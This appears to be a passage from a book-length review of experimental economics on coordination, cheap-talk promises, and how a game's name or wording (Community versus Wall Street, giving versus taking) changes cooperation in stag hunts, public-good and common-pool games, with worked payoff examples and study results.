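Level-k reasoning can also explain the odd reversal in the X-and-Y experiment. Suppose each player thinks there is a 52 per cent chance that the other will choose the option the other prefers. If matching on the other's preferred option pays a player 5 and matching on her own pays 5.1, her expected payoffs are 0.52 × 5, or 2.60, for the other's option and 0.48 × 5.1, or about 2.45, for her own. Both players therefore choose the other's preferred option and fail to coordinate. If matching on her own option pays 6 instead, its expected payoff rises to 2.88, so both choose their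 own preferred option and again fail to coordinate. Team reasoners would have ignored the 2 per cent difference between 5 and 5.1 and both chosen X.

Other results favour team reasoning. In the colour question, a level-1 player who expected her partner to answer as people do when picking freely would have said "blue", yet most people who were trying to match said "red". Bardsley and colleagues (2010) had the same people pick a label, guess what a picker had chosen, and try to match a partner, with the same labels each time. They found some support for each account. Crawford and his co-authors doubt that free picks show what a level-1 player expects in a game, since she knows the other person is playing too.

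Neither team reasoning nor level-k reasoning explains the stag-hunt experiments on its own. Cooperation fell to 9 per cent in the hardest of Dal Bó and colleagues' 16 games, which would not have happened if everyone reasoned as a team. But at least 39 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of every game, and none would have done so in the hardest one if everyone were a level-k player starting from a coin toss.

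### Is cooperation itself a focal point?

The cooperative equilibrium of a stag hunt already stands out because it gives everyone the most. Judging from experiments with neutral labels, this leads many people to cooperate at first but often doesn't keep them cooperating. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), 55 to 60 per cent of choices were cooperative in the first two rounds of stag hunts without communication, and 35 to 40 per cent in the last two. In the safest version of the game, cooperating was worthwhile only if a player was at least two-thirds sure that the other would cooperate, and in the riskiest, seven-eighths sure, so even the initial level of cooperation was too low to justify it.

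Drawing attention to generous behaviour may not help either. In *Salience in Public Goods Games*, Kistler, Su and Thöni (2022) made either the highest or the lowest contribution in a group more prominent and found no systematic effect on cooperation. But in a standard public-good game, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium for selfish players, so prominence could not have helped them choose between equilibria.

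An equal split is a natural focal point when the players are identical. In the six-player collective-risk game, 20 units each is the only division of the target that treats everybody alike. If three players instead start with 60 units and three with 20, the group still has 240 units in total, but at least three plans are equal in some sense. All six could give 20, which would leave the poorer players with nothing. They could all give half of what they have, so that the richer players give 30 and the poorer ones 10. Or they could all finish with 20, so that the richer players give 40 and the poorer ones nothing. Each plan raises exactly 120 units, but the richer and poorer players have opposite interests in choosing among them. The X-and-Y results suggest that a focal point would be least reliable in a case like this.

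### Aumann's argument about promises

Players who lack a focal point could try to create one by talking. Economists call talk "cheap" if it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate may carry no information even if cooperation is an equilibrium, an argument that had troubled Harsanyi and Selten before he published it. His example has the same payoffs as the let's-get-9 game. Even if Ann plans to defect, she wants Bob to cooperate, because she gets 8 if he does and 7 if he doesn't. She will therefore promise to cooperate whatever she plans to do, so Bob learns nothing from her promise.

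The argument holds only if *T*, the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, is greater than *P*, the payoff when both defect. If the two are equal, a defector has no reason to mislead. If *T* is less than *P*, as in the lagoon where the village fines a crew that is the only one to take freely, a defector would rather the other crew defected too, so a promise of restraint is believable. But in most commons *T* will be greater than *P*, because someone who takes freely gains when her neighbour leaves more behind.

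Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. If Ann expects Bob to believe her, she gets 9 by keeping her promise and only 8 by breaking it. Farrell had suggested earlier that Aumann's argument is compelling if Ann decides what to do before she speaks, but that if she speaks first, she may well do what she has led Bob to expect.

### Promises in stag hunts

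An experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1992) showed that talk can help, but it did not test Aumann's argument, because a defector earned 800 points whatever the other player did. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Clark, Kay and Sefton ran the same game with 80 people in Manchester and gave another 80 a version in which a defector earned 900 points against a cooperator and 700 against another defector. In half the sessions of each game, both players announced their intentions before choosing. In Barcelona, Charness had one player send the other a written message in three stag hunts, all of which met Aumann's condition, and in a prisoner's dilemma.

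**How often both players cooperated**

| Experiment | Does a defector gain if the other cooperates? | Who sends a message | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | No | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Yes | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
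| Charness, stag hunts | Yes | One player | 13–21% | 86% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | One player | Not tested | 2% |

The Manchester results support Aumann. People promised to cooperate about equally often in both games, but when both players had promised, more than 96 per cent of choices were cooperative in the first game and fewer than half in the second. In the second game, talk also increased the share of pairs in which only one player cooperated, from 27 to 47 per cent.

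In Barcelona, however, 94 per cent of the players who promised to cooperate in a stag hunt did so, as did 94 per cent of those who received such a promise. The amount a lone cooperator stood to lose made little difference. In the riskiest version, cooperation had a basin of 1/8, the same as in Clark and colleagues' second game.

Nobody has fully explained the gap between 18.5 and 86 per cent. Charness's players wrote on paper instead of typing, which may have made them feel more committed. But in the prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of their messages promised cooperation, and they kept only 12 per cent of those promises. In Barcelona only one player communicated, which might have made it clearer who was leading, although in Cooper and colleagues' experiment one-way messages worked less well than two-way ones.

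Players may also have to coordinate on whether to believe promises. Clark and colleagues point out that it is always an equilibrium for everyone to ignore what is said. In the second Manchester game, a player had to be seven-eighths sure that the other would cooperate before cooperating was the better reply. After two promises the other player was less than 50 per cent likely to cooperate, so it was better to defect. In Barcelona the other player was 94 per cent likely to cooperate after a promise, so it was better to cooperate. Experience could therefore confirm what players in each place believed about promises, and a small initial difference in trust could have led to opposite results.

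Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion by having the sender record her action before writing her message. The results varied widely and did not differ dramatically from those without communication. So a promise may influence a speaker who hasn't yet decided what to do, as well as inform the listener.

### Talking about a shared resource

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues added conversation to the eight-player commons game. Players could discuss almost anything face to face, but could not make binding agreements. Falk and colleagues report the results as percentages of the maximum net yield, where net yield is what the group earns from the resource beyond what it could have earned elsewhere. Groups obtained 21 per cent without discussion, 55 per cent with a single discussion and 73 per cent with repeated discussions.

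Modest changes in behaviour may have produced these figures. A group that takes *X* units has a net yield of 18*X* − 0.25*X*², which is highest at 36 units. A group that always took 68 units would get 21 per cent of the maximum, one that took 60 would get about 55 per cent, and one that took 55 would get about 72 per cent. Players typically agreed on a fixed amount each, such as 5 units. If all eight had kept to 5, or 40 units in total, they would have got 99 per cent, so even the groups that talked repeatedly must often have agreed on more or broken their agreements.

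If all the players are selfish, talk should have no effect on a commons with only one equilibrium. Falk and colleagues explain the improvement partly by assuming that some players care about fairness, which can turn the commons into a coordination game. In their two-player illustration, each player earns 10 if both use the commons moderately and 5 if both use it heavily. If only one uses it heavily, that player earns 15 and the other earns nothing. If both players dislike exploiting each other enough that the 15 is worth only 9 to them, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. It is precarious, because each player has to be at least five-sixths sure that the other will show restraint. A discussion that leads them to expect restraint could therefore change the outcome without changing their preferences.

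That can't be the whole explanation for groups of eight. Most of them would probably include a selfish member, and one is enough to rule out equal restraint in the fairness model, so something must have restrained the selfish players. Falk and colleagues suggest that people who talk face to face can express approval and disapproval, which would act as mild punishment. The players also kept using the resource together after talking, so they had a reason to keep the others' goodwill, at least until the last rounds.

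Other experiments confirm that talk increases cooperation in social dilemmas, where each person does best by not cooperating. According to Falk and colleagues, David Sally's 1995 analysis of more than 100 experiments found that communication raised cooperation by about 45 per cent on average in one-shot games and 40 per cent in repeated ones. They also cite evidence that the effect depends largely on people meeting face to face. This may be why written promises did so little in Charness's prisoner's dilemma experiment, although his players also changed partners every round and could not discuss anything. Crawford considers it an open question why communication matters for cooperation, and whether natural language does something abstract signals cannot.

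## How much does wording change cooperation among people?

In the best-known experiment on wording, changing the game's name roughly doubled cooperation, even though the new name left the payoffs unchanged and, unlike promises or discussion, gave players very little information about one another. Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects, and several have found no effect or the opposite one.

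### The Wall Street Game

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students, and then Israeli pilots and their instructors, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They told some players it was the "Wall Street Game" and others it was the "Community Game". Players cooperated more under the Community name, both in the first round and over the whole game.

Changing a game's name from the Wall Street Game to the Community Game can double the cooperation rate, according to *Another frame, another game* (Gerlach and Jaeger, 2016), a review of framing in economic games. Another review, *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), reports a gap of 34.6 percentage points among 48 people who played seven rounds with the same partner. Together, these figures imply that players cooperated in about a third of choices under the Wall Street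 name and about two-thirds under the Community name.

The experiments also compared the effect of the game's name with that of the players' reputations. Before play began, other people used those reputations to predict what the players would do. Liberman and colleagues found that these predictions did not distinguish the players who cooperated from those who defected. The predictors also expected the name to matter far less than it did, and a separate questionnaire study suggested that most people would make the same mistake.

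With only 48 players, neither result is precise. If half of them played under each name and we count one choice per player, the margin of error is about 27 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 8 to 61 points. A sample this small could also miss a modest link between reputation and behaviour.

### Other names and other players

In 1974, long before the Wall Street Game, Eiser and Bhavnani found that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma described as international negotiations than in one described as economic bargaining. The 2023 review covers 11 later experiments with real money. Six of them compared a cooperative label with a commercial or tax-related one and have a reported effect size.

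**How much more people cooperated under the cooperative label**

| Year | Labels | Game | Players | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Community or Wall Street | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | 48 | +34.6 |
| 2012 | Community or Stock Market | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2020 | Community or Stock Exchange | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 204 | +10.7 |
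| 2014 | Teamwork or Paying Taxes | Public good, groups of four | 168 | +8.7 |
| 2009 | Community or Stock Exchange | Public good, groups of four | 93 | −0.5 |
| 2015 | Community or Banker | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 52 | −8.9 |

The six differences average about 10 points, or 13 if larger experiments count for more. These averages are only a rough guide because they mix shares of cooperative choices, from the prisoner's dilemma, with shares of the money that players could have contributed, from the public good games. The two smallest experiments produced the largest positive effect and the largest negative one, as one would expect if chance accounted for much of the difference between studies.

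Most of these experiments were too small to establish whether wording changes cooperation. If half of people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a better name for the game would raise this by 10 percentage points, an experimenter would need nearly 800 players to have an 80 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result. A non-significant result from 50 or 200 players is therefore weak evidence that wording has no effect.

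In a game with two equilibria, such as a stag hunt, an effect of 10 points could still decide the outcome if the group was already close to its tipping point. But all 11 experiments used prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games in which defecting always earned a player more in a single round, so they don't measure how names affect people in a stag hunt.

Four of the 11 compared a label with neutral wording, and none found a significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. The largest effect was in Norway, where Rege and Telle (2004) asked some groups of ten to put money into a "community box" and others to put it into a "box". Contributions were 20.7 points higher with the community wording, but with only 40 participants the result narrowly missed significance.

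*Accounting for preferences and beliefs* also reports a new experiment in which 188 people in Zürich played a public-good game called the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or simply the Game. Each had to enter the name on the computer before starting, so nobody could miss it. When they made a single decision, the name had no clear effect. The same people then played ten more rounds in changing groups, and contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name, where contributions fell steeply. A name may matter more once people start reacting to what others have done, but the two results aren't independent because they come from the same people.

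### When "community" lowers cooperation

Dufwenberg and colleagues ran their three-player public-good game with 255 people in Bonn. The instructions called it either "the experiment" or "the community experiment" (*Gemeinschaftsexperiment*). Players contributed an average of 5.2 of their 20 units under the neutral name and 3.5 under the community name, about a third less. The evidence for a real difference is borderline, with a p-value of 0.06 in a direct comparison of the two groups and 0.034 in a regression that also accounts for whether players gave or took.

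The same experiment had the opposite result in Switzerland, where the community label raised contributions. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, relay the economists' explanation that, for historical reasons, *Gemeinschaft* has negative connotations in Germany and positive ones in Switzerland. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. Testing it would require measuring what the word means to people first and then predicting how they will play.

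Differences in the meaning of a German word can't explain a reversal between the two English names. Cartwright and Drouvelis (2020), in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, used a repeated game in which some players moved first and others followed. Average contributions were significantly higher when they called it the Wall Street Game than when they called it the Community Game. They also varied whether players were "leaders" and "followers" or just first and second movers. Perhaps Wall Street suggests something different when there is somebody to follow, but nobody predicted the reversal from the name. (Both this experiment and the one in Bonn also recorded what players expected of one another, which bears on why labels work.)

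So an experimenter can't assume that a friendly word will increase cooperation. The effect seems to depend on who hears the word and what they are doing at the time, and so far the only reliable way to determine it has been to test the wording.

### Giving or leaving alone

Wording can also change whether cooperation sounds like helping others or like not harming them. Suppose that every token in a group project pays 0.4 to each of four members. The instructions could stress that contributing a token earns each of the others 0.4, or that keeping it costs each of them 0.4. The payoffs are the same either way, but in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1995), James Andreoni found that people contributed more when the instructions stressed the benefit to others.

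Another design changes whether the tokens start with the players or in the common pool. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, put people into groups of four with 80 tokens between them. In the "provision" version, each member held 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to the pool. In the "maintenance" version, all 80 started in the pool and each member could withdraw up to 20. In both versions, a token in the pool paid 0.4 to each member and a token outside it paid 1 to its holder, so everyone earned 32 if all the tokens ended up in the pool and 20 if none did.

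Among 288 students who decided once, the pool ended up with an average of 32.6 tokens in provision groups, which had to fill it, and 23.8 in maintenance groups, which only had to leave it alone. Nearly a quarter of the maintenance groups had less than a tenth of their tokens in the pool at the end, and none of the provision groups did. One might expect the opposite, since people often prefer to leave things as they are.

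The result held up when Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, repeated the one-off game with about 700 Americans online. The Americans put 52 per cent of their tokens in the pool under provision and left 39 per cent there under maintenance, compared with 41 and 30 per cent among the students. Because the gap of 11 to 13 points appeared in two large samples, it is firmer evidence than any single result on labels.

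Other researchers have not always found this gap. Of ten earlier studies that Gächter and colleagues cite, four found more cooperation in giving than in taking, one found less and five found no significant difference. In Bonn, where half the players gave and half took, cooperation averaged 5.2 of 20 units in giving and 3.8 in taking, a difference of borderline significance.

To see whether chance could produce such a mixed record, Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments. They had asked each participant how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, and how much they expected the others to contribute. Together, the answers predicted people's actual choices fairly well, so the researchers could draw participants at random and work out what each simulated group would have done. Cooperation was lower under maintenance in 70 per cent of the simulated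 experiments, so even if the effect is real, about three in ten experiments would fail to show it.

Participants' answers also showed where the gap came from. Under provision, 64 per cent were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others did, compared with 42 per cent under maintenance. The share who gave nothing regardless of what others did was 17 per cent under provision and 28 per cent under maintenance.

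Some of these people may have misunderstood the game, so Gächter and colleagues paid 696 other students for correct answers to questions about it. One question was how much a person who wants to make as much money as possible should contribute if the others contribute everything. Under maintenance, 94 per cent correctly answered "nothing", compared with 86 per cent under provision. Provision therefore confused more people, in a way that could inflate their contributions. But after the researchers allowed for such mistakes, people were still more likely to be conditional cooperators under provision. In a separate survey, people judged full cooperation kinder when it meant giving, and complete selfishness less kind when it meant refusing to give, even though the consequences were identical.

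Whether people are more generous when giving or when taking depends on the game. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments with more than 7,000 decisions and found that people were more generous when the other person started with the money and they could take it than when they started with it and could give it away. This is the reverse of the pattern in public goods games.

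### Whether the gap lasts

The difference between provision and maintenance faded when the members of each group kept changing. Over 27 rounds, the pool shrank towards 5 per cent of its best level in both versions. When groups stayed together, the initial gap persisted, and the pool averaged 16.9 tokens under provision and 10.6 under maintenance, both far below 80.

The gap closed in another 27-round experiment with fixed groups, where members could fine each other by paying 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The pool averaged 44.1 tokens under provision and 43.1 under maintenance. People punished selfishness more severely under maintenance, and those they punished responded more strongly, which made up for the weaker voluntary cooperation. A group that can enforce cooperation well may therefore gain little from better wording.

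### Games without a name

Players may supply their own frame even when a game is described neutrally, which experimenters usually treat as the absence of a frame, because an abstract game can remind them of something familiar. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed papers in five leading economics journals and found that even researchers had linked neutrally worded public-good games to many different situations, including teamwork, charity, taxation and environmental policy.

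Eriksson and Strimling tested whether such associations act like labels. They had Americans play a four-player public-good game online. Each player divided 100 units between themselves and a common pot, which would be doubled and shared equally among the four. Some players were told it was "The Teamwork Game" and others "The Paying Taxes Game". A third group played the game without a name and said whether it clearly reminded them of teamwork or of paying taxes. Players had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for their decision, at 10 cents a unit.

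**Average contribution out of 100 units**

| | Teamwork | Not teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| **Label supplied** | 58.6 ("Teamwork") | 49.9 ("Paying Taxes") |
| **No label, association asked after deciding** | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| **No label, association asked before deciding** | 52.7 | 39.1 |

People who thought of teamwork unprompted gave about as much as those who had read the word in the title. Thinking of taxes made no difference by itself. Eriksson and Strimling suggest that the tax label lowered contributions by making people less likely to think of teamwork. They also cite a Japanese study by Yamagishi and colleagues (2013), in which people who saw several two-player games as collaborative cooperated more in them. Seeing the games as business transactions was not linked to greater cooperation.

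The experimenters assigned the labels but only observed the associations, so generous people may just be more likely to think of teamwork. In two further experiments, Eriksson and Strimling tried to shift the associations by telling some participants that people commonly put all their money in the pot, and others that people commonly put in none. The first message raised the share who thought of teamwork from 63 to 79 per cent. When the decisions were paid, it also raised contributions by 14.1 units. The researchers attribute 3.6 of those units to the change in associations, though the plausible range is 0.6 to 8.6. This estimate doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because people also learned from the message what to expect from others, and those expectations could have affected both their associations and their contributions.

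If associations do work like labels, they help explain why a cooperative name so rarely beats neutral wording. In the version that asked about associations afterwards, 76 per cent of players had thought of teamwork unprompted. They gave about 8 units more than the rest, so if the remaining quarter had given as much, the average would have risen by only about 2 units. The actual averages were 58.6 with the teamwork label, about 55 with no label and 49.9 with the tax label. The difference between the teamwork label and no label was therefore about 4 units, less than half the gap between the two labels.

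## Does a frame change what people want or what they expect?

A friendlier name for a game could raise cooperation by changing what players want. They might care more about one another, or feel more strongly that they ought to cooperate. Or the name could change only what they expect the other players to do. In that case, it can help only if expecting cooperation gives people a reason to cooperate, as in a stag hunt. It should have no effect when players don't have to predict anyone else's choice, and it could backfire in a commons where each user gains more from taking when the others hold back. Experimenters have used these differences to test whether frames change what people want or what they expect.

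### How a change in expectations changes behaviour

In the second lagoon, each crew gets 90 if both hold back and 60 if both take freely. If only one takes freely, it gets 45 and the other gets 30. A crew should therefore hold back if it is at least 40 per cent sure that the other will.

**What a crew expects to earn in the second lagoon**

| Chance that the other crew holds back | Holding back | Taking freely |
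|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 58.50 |
| 35% | 51 | 54.75 |
| 45% | 57 | 53.25 |
| 80% | 78 | 48 |

A name that raises a crew's estimate from 35 to 45 per cent therefore changes the crew's choice, but a larger rise, from 10 to 35 per cent or from 45 to 80, does not.

People's estimates differ, so the name's effect on a large group depends on how many members' estimates it raises above 40 per cent. If it adds 10 points to everyone's estimate, only those who started between 30 and 40 per cent will switch. That is one player in ten if the estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, but everybody if all the estimates were between 30 and 40.

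Now suppose that the name doesn't change the crews' estimates but makes holding back feel good, which adds 7.5 to its worth for each crew. Both choices are then worth 55.50 at an estimate of 30 per cent, so a crew needs to be only 30 per cent sure that the other will hold back. The crews that switch are again those with estimates between 30 and 40 per cent. An experimenter who sees only the crews' choices can't tell whether the name changed what they wanted or what they expected.

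Most framing experiments use a prisoner's dilemma, where expectations can matter only to people who are willing to cooperate if others do. Suppose two cooperators earn 50 each, two defectors earn 20 each, a lone defector earns 80 and a lone cooperator earns 5. For a player with a β of 0.6 in the fairness model, the dislike of being 75 ahead reduces the value of the 80 to 35. She would therefore rather cooperate with a cooperator, for 50, and defect against a defector, for 20. If we ignore any dislike of being behind, she should cooperate when she thinks the other player is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Disliking being behind would raise that threshold.

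### Taking away the other player's choice

Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson, Johanna Mollerstrom and Sara Munkhammar used that dilemma, with payoffs in Swedish kronor, in experiments they published in a 2012 article, reprinted in Mollerstrom's *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2013). In the first experiment, 448 students in Stockholm each made one decision. When both members of a pair chose, 26.4 per cent cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9 per cent in the "Community Game".

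In two further versions, only one member of each pair made a choice. A computer chose for the other, who knew nothing about the game but received the money. The computer cooperated as often as people had when both members chose under the same name. The player knew how this rate was set but not what it was. In these versions, the effect of the name disappeared.

If the Community name had made people care more about others, it should still have raised cooperation, because the other person's earnings were still at stake. The result also fits poorly with the simplest version of the belief explanation. The computer was copying people who had played under the same name, so anyone who expected more cooperation from people in the Community Game should have expected more from the computer too, and a conditional cooperator who cares only about how much each person earns should have behaved as before.

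Mollerstrom and her co-authors therefore favour a model in which intentions matter. In this model, some people are selfish and the rest are conditional altruists, who care about the other player's earnings only if they aren't earning less themselves and don't believe the other player is selfish. Suppose that when both conditions hold, a conditional altruist values the other player's money as much as her own. In the ordinary Community Game, she should cooperate if at least half of the players are like her. When a computer chooses for the other player, she should cooperate only if more than four-fifths are. The threshold is higher because the computer may cooperate on behalf of a selfish person, whom she doesn't want to reward, or defect on behalf of an unselfish one, whom she would rather not hurt. So the belief explanation can still hold, but only for people who care why the other player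 cooperated.

A second experiment tested whether people cooperate under the Community name to make a good impression. The computer still chose for the passive player, but that player now knew about the game and could judge the other's decision. The name still had no effect.

In a third experiment, one player moved first and the other responded, and again the game's name had no effect. A second mover doesn't have to guess what the first will do. A first mover who expects a conditional cooperator to follow her also has a good reason to cooperate, whatever the game is called. In 2000, Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari had similarly found that people favoured members of their own group much less when the players moved in turn.

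The behaviour of second movers is the strongest evidence here that names don't change preferences, but it can easily miss a small change. In the lagoon, the extra 7.5 for holding back would not alter the reply of a crew that already knew the other's choice. If the other crew held back, it would get 97.5 from holding back and 45 from taking freely. If the other crew took freely, it would get 37.5 from holding back and 60 from taking freely. It would therefore still match the other crew's choice unless the bonus were above 30. Among many different people, a small bonus would change the choices of the few who were nearly indifferent, but detecting them would take a lot of players. The four economists also acknowledge that they compared simultaneous and sequential play across separate experiments, and that a direct comparison within one experiment would have been better.

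*Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) reported that women responded strongly to the social frame in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and men did not. This fits the belief explanation if more of the women than of the men were conditional cooperators close to their break-even point. The same result could also occur if the frame changed women's preferences but not men's.

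### When there is nobody to predict

In a dictator game, a frame can't work by changing what the dictator expects the other person to do, because the other person makes no decision. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, compared the two games using similar rules and the same pool of participants in Cologne.

In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, 106 people each started with 100 units. Some chose how many units to send to their partner, and the experimenters doubled whatever they sent. Others chose how many to take from their partner, and the experimenters doubled whatever they left. The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take". People who could send units cooperated more than twice as much as those who could take them, and also expected more cooperation from their partners.

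Another 96 people played as dictators, with 200 units either in their own account or in the recipient's. The direction of the transfer had no significant effect, with a regression estimate of −3.6, compared with −36 in the prisoner's dilemma. The margin of error was about 18 either way, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Goerg and colleagues report that social frames also had no significant effect on generosity in the dictator games of *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011).

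In other dictator experiments, wording has affected generosity. Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo had dictators choose between keeping 50 cents and letting the recipient have it. People were more generous when the instructions called the decision stealing or taking than when they called it giving or donating. The pooled results of 39 experiments, mentioned earlier, also showed more generosity when dictators could take than when they could give. So frames can affect behavior even when only one person acts, although subtle changes of wording often do very little.

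### Expectations about expectations

Even a framing effect in a dictator game doesn't prove that preferences have changed, because people may worry about disappointing each other, as in the "let's split a grand" example. Dufwenberg and colleagues call this guilt aversion and apply it to their three-player public-good game. If player *i* contributes *a*ᵢ of her 20 units, her utility is

*U*ᵢ = 20 − *a*ᵢ + 0.5(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃) − γᵢ max(0, *c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)

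Here *c*ᵢ is the average amount she thinks the other two expect her to contribute, and γᵢ measures how much she minds giving less than that. Each unit she contributes costs her 1 and returns 0.5. Until she reaches *c*ᵢ, it also spares her guilt worth γᵢ. So she gives nothing if γᵢ is below 0.5, and exactly what she thinks the others expect if it is above 0.5.

Suppose a new name raises *c*ᵢ from 4 to 7. A sufficiently guilt-averse player will also raise her contribution from 4 to 7, even if her forecast of what the others will give and her character, represented by γᵢ, stay the same. There is no tipping point in this case, because every change in *c*ᵢ changes her contribution.

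In the Bonn experiment, the frames changed both what players expected others to contribute and what they thought others expected of them. Contributions were related to both beliefs. The results therefore fit guilt aversion, but they fit equally well with reciprocity, in which people respond to how kind they expect others to be. Beliefs can still explain the lower contributions under the "community" label, because a pleasant word doesn't necessarily raise expectations.

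Guilt aversion also changes what the Cologne experiment can tell us. The dictators' answers about what they thought recipients expected didn't differ significantly between the two frames, so a guilt-averse dictator would have had no reason to behave differently. The experiment shows that this particular frame had little effect on dictators, but leaves open what would happen if a frame did change what they thought recipients expected.

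### When expecting more makes people do less

Another test uses games that reward opposite responses to the same expectation. In Masiliūnas and Nax (2020), in *Framing and Repeated Competition*, pairs of players each choose a number from 0 to 1,000, and a higher number is more competitive. Both would do best together by choosing 0, but the equilibrium for selfish players is 250 each. If a player expects her rival to choose *y*, her own best choice is

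- 187.5 + *y*/4 in a game of strategic complements, where a more competitive rival makes it worth competing harder
- 312.5 − *y*/4 in a game of strategic substitutes, where a more competitive rival makes it worth backing off

Suppose business language leads a player to expect her rival to choose 450 rather than 250. She should now choose 300 in the first game and 200 in the second. If the language instead makes her want to beat her rival, she should choose a higher number in both games.

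Players read either abstract instructions or instructions in the language of business and competition. The business wording raised the average choice by 60 per cent under complements and by a statistically insignificant 6 per cent under substitutes. In a contest for shares of a prize, which combines features of both games, the increase was 16 per cent. One would expect this ordering if changes in beliefs and preferences reinforced each other under complements and roughly cancelled out under substitutes. Masiliūnas and Nax conclude that the wording affected choices mostly by changing beliefs and slightly by changing preferences.

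Beliefs alone would have had to change enormously to explain the 60 per cent increase. If players would otherwise have chosen 250, the increase would take them to 400, which is the best reply to a rival expected to choose 850. The clearest case of the reversal that a pure belief explanation predicts comes from 2004, when Steffen Huck and colleagues found that pairs of players in a market game with strategic substitutes competed less under business wording than under abstract wording. The new experiment did not reproduce this result, and the 2004 study found no significant effect in larger markets.

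The effect of the wording also shrank over the rounds, as one would expect if players were correcting mistaken beliefs. Two players who expect 450 from each other will both choose 300 under complements. If they then expect 300, they will choose 262.5, and their choices will keep falling towards 250. Players in a stag hunt don't correct their beliefs in this way. If two crews in the lagoon each come to think the other 45 per cent likely to hold back, both will hold back, and each will then see that it was right to trust the other. A frame that works through beliefs could therefore have a lasting effect in a stag hunt but only a temporary one under complements.

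### Public goods and common pools

In many commons, people gain by taking more when others take less, so leading users to expect restraint from each other may not protect the resource. Andreoni found in a 1995 experiment that people contributed more when the instructions stressed the benefit to others. He suggested that wording might partly explain why people cooperate more in public-good games than in common-pool games. *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons* (Isaksen, Brekke and Richter, 2018) tested this with 312 students in Oslo.

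Groups of four played for ten rounds, and in each round every member divided 60 tokens between two accounts. In the positive wording, players read how tokens in one account helped the other members, and in the negative wording, they read how tokens in the other account hurt those members. The researchers measured cooperation on a scale where 0 per cent is the equilibrium for selfish players and 100 per cent is the best result for the group.

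**Average cooperation under each wording**

| Game | Groups | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public good | 27 | 46% | 26% |
| Public good with diminishing returns | 12 | 21% | 18% |
| Common-pool resource | 39 | −3% | −13% |

In the linear public good, a token in the common account always pays each member 20, and a token kept pays its owner 40. A selfish player's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Conditional cooperators who expect more cooperation from others can therefore act on that expectation without facing a greater temptation to defect.

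In the common-pool game, a player who takes *x* units when the group takes *X* earns

40(60 − *x*) + (240 − *X*)*x*

If the other three players take 40 each, a selfish player should also take 40. If they take only 25 each, the amount that is best for the group, she should take 60, the most she can. A frame that convinces her the others will hold back therefore gives her a reason to take more. People who want to reward restraint have a reason to take less, and the two effects may cancel out.

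Members share the benefits equally in the game with diminishing returns, as they do in the linear game, which suggests that this temptation is enough to weaken the framing effect. Marc Willinger and Anthony Ziegelmeyer found a framing effect in another non-linear public-good game, but contributing in that game did not become less profitable as others gave more.

The contrast between the games is less certain than the averages suggest. On the researchers' scale, the framing effect was 20 points in the linear game and 10 in the commons, a difference that could be due to chance. The middle game had only 12 groups, too few to rule out a 20-point effect. In tokens, however, the effect was about 12 out of 60 in the linear game and only 1.5 in the commons, because the selfish equilibrium and the group's best result were much closer in the commons.

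The gap in the commons was just significant in one statistical test (p = 0.049), but not in another that allowed for group members influencing one another (p = 0.12). The gap also appeared only after the third round. If the wording had coordinated people's expectations, the gap should have appeared at the start. Under either wording, the groups took slightly more than selfish players would in equilibrium.

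Isaksen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in deforestation, overfishing and pollution. It should arise wherever restraint by others makes taking more profitable. But if the belief explanation is right, a good frame could help in a commons with a threshold and two equilibria. The Oslo experiment didn't test such a commons.

### Asking people what they expect

Liberman and colleagues measured expectations directly in a study of 40 Israeli trainee pilots. Those playing the "Kommuna Game" expected more first-round cooperation than those playing the "Bursa Game", named after the stock exchange. But players who expected cooperation were relatively likely to cooperate only under the Kommuna name, so the name may have affected their willingness to return cooperation as well as their expectations. Mollerstrom and her co-authors point out that the game had several rounds, and players may instead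 have had different expectations about the later ones.

Studies that control statistically for players' beliefs have produced conflicting results. In 2020, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* reported that the effect of the Community and Wall Street names disappeared after controlling for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) report from two studies that framing effects remain after controlling for beliefs. Contributions were lowest when the game had the Community name and the instructions called players first and second movers instead of leaders and followers, mainly because first movers gave less and second movers responded by giving less too.

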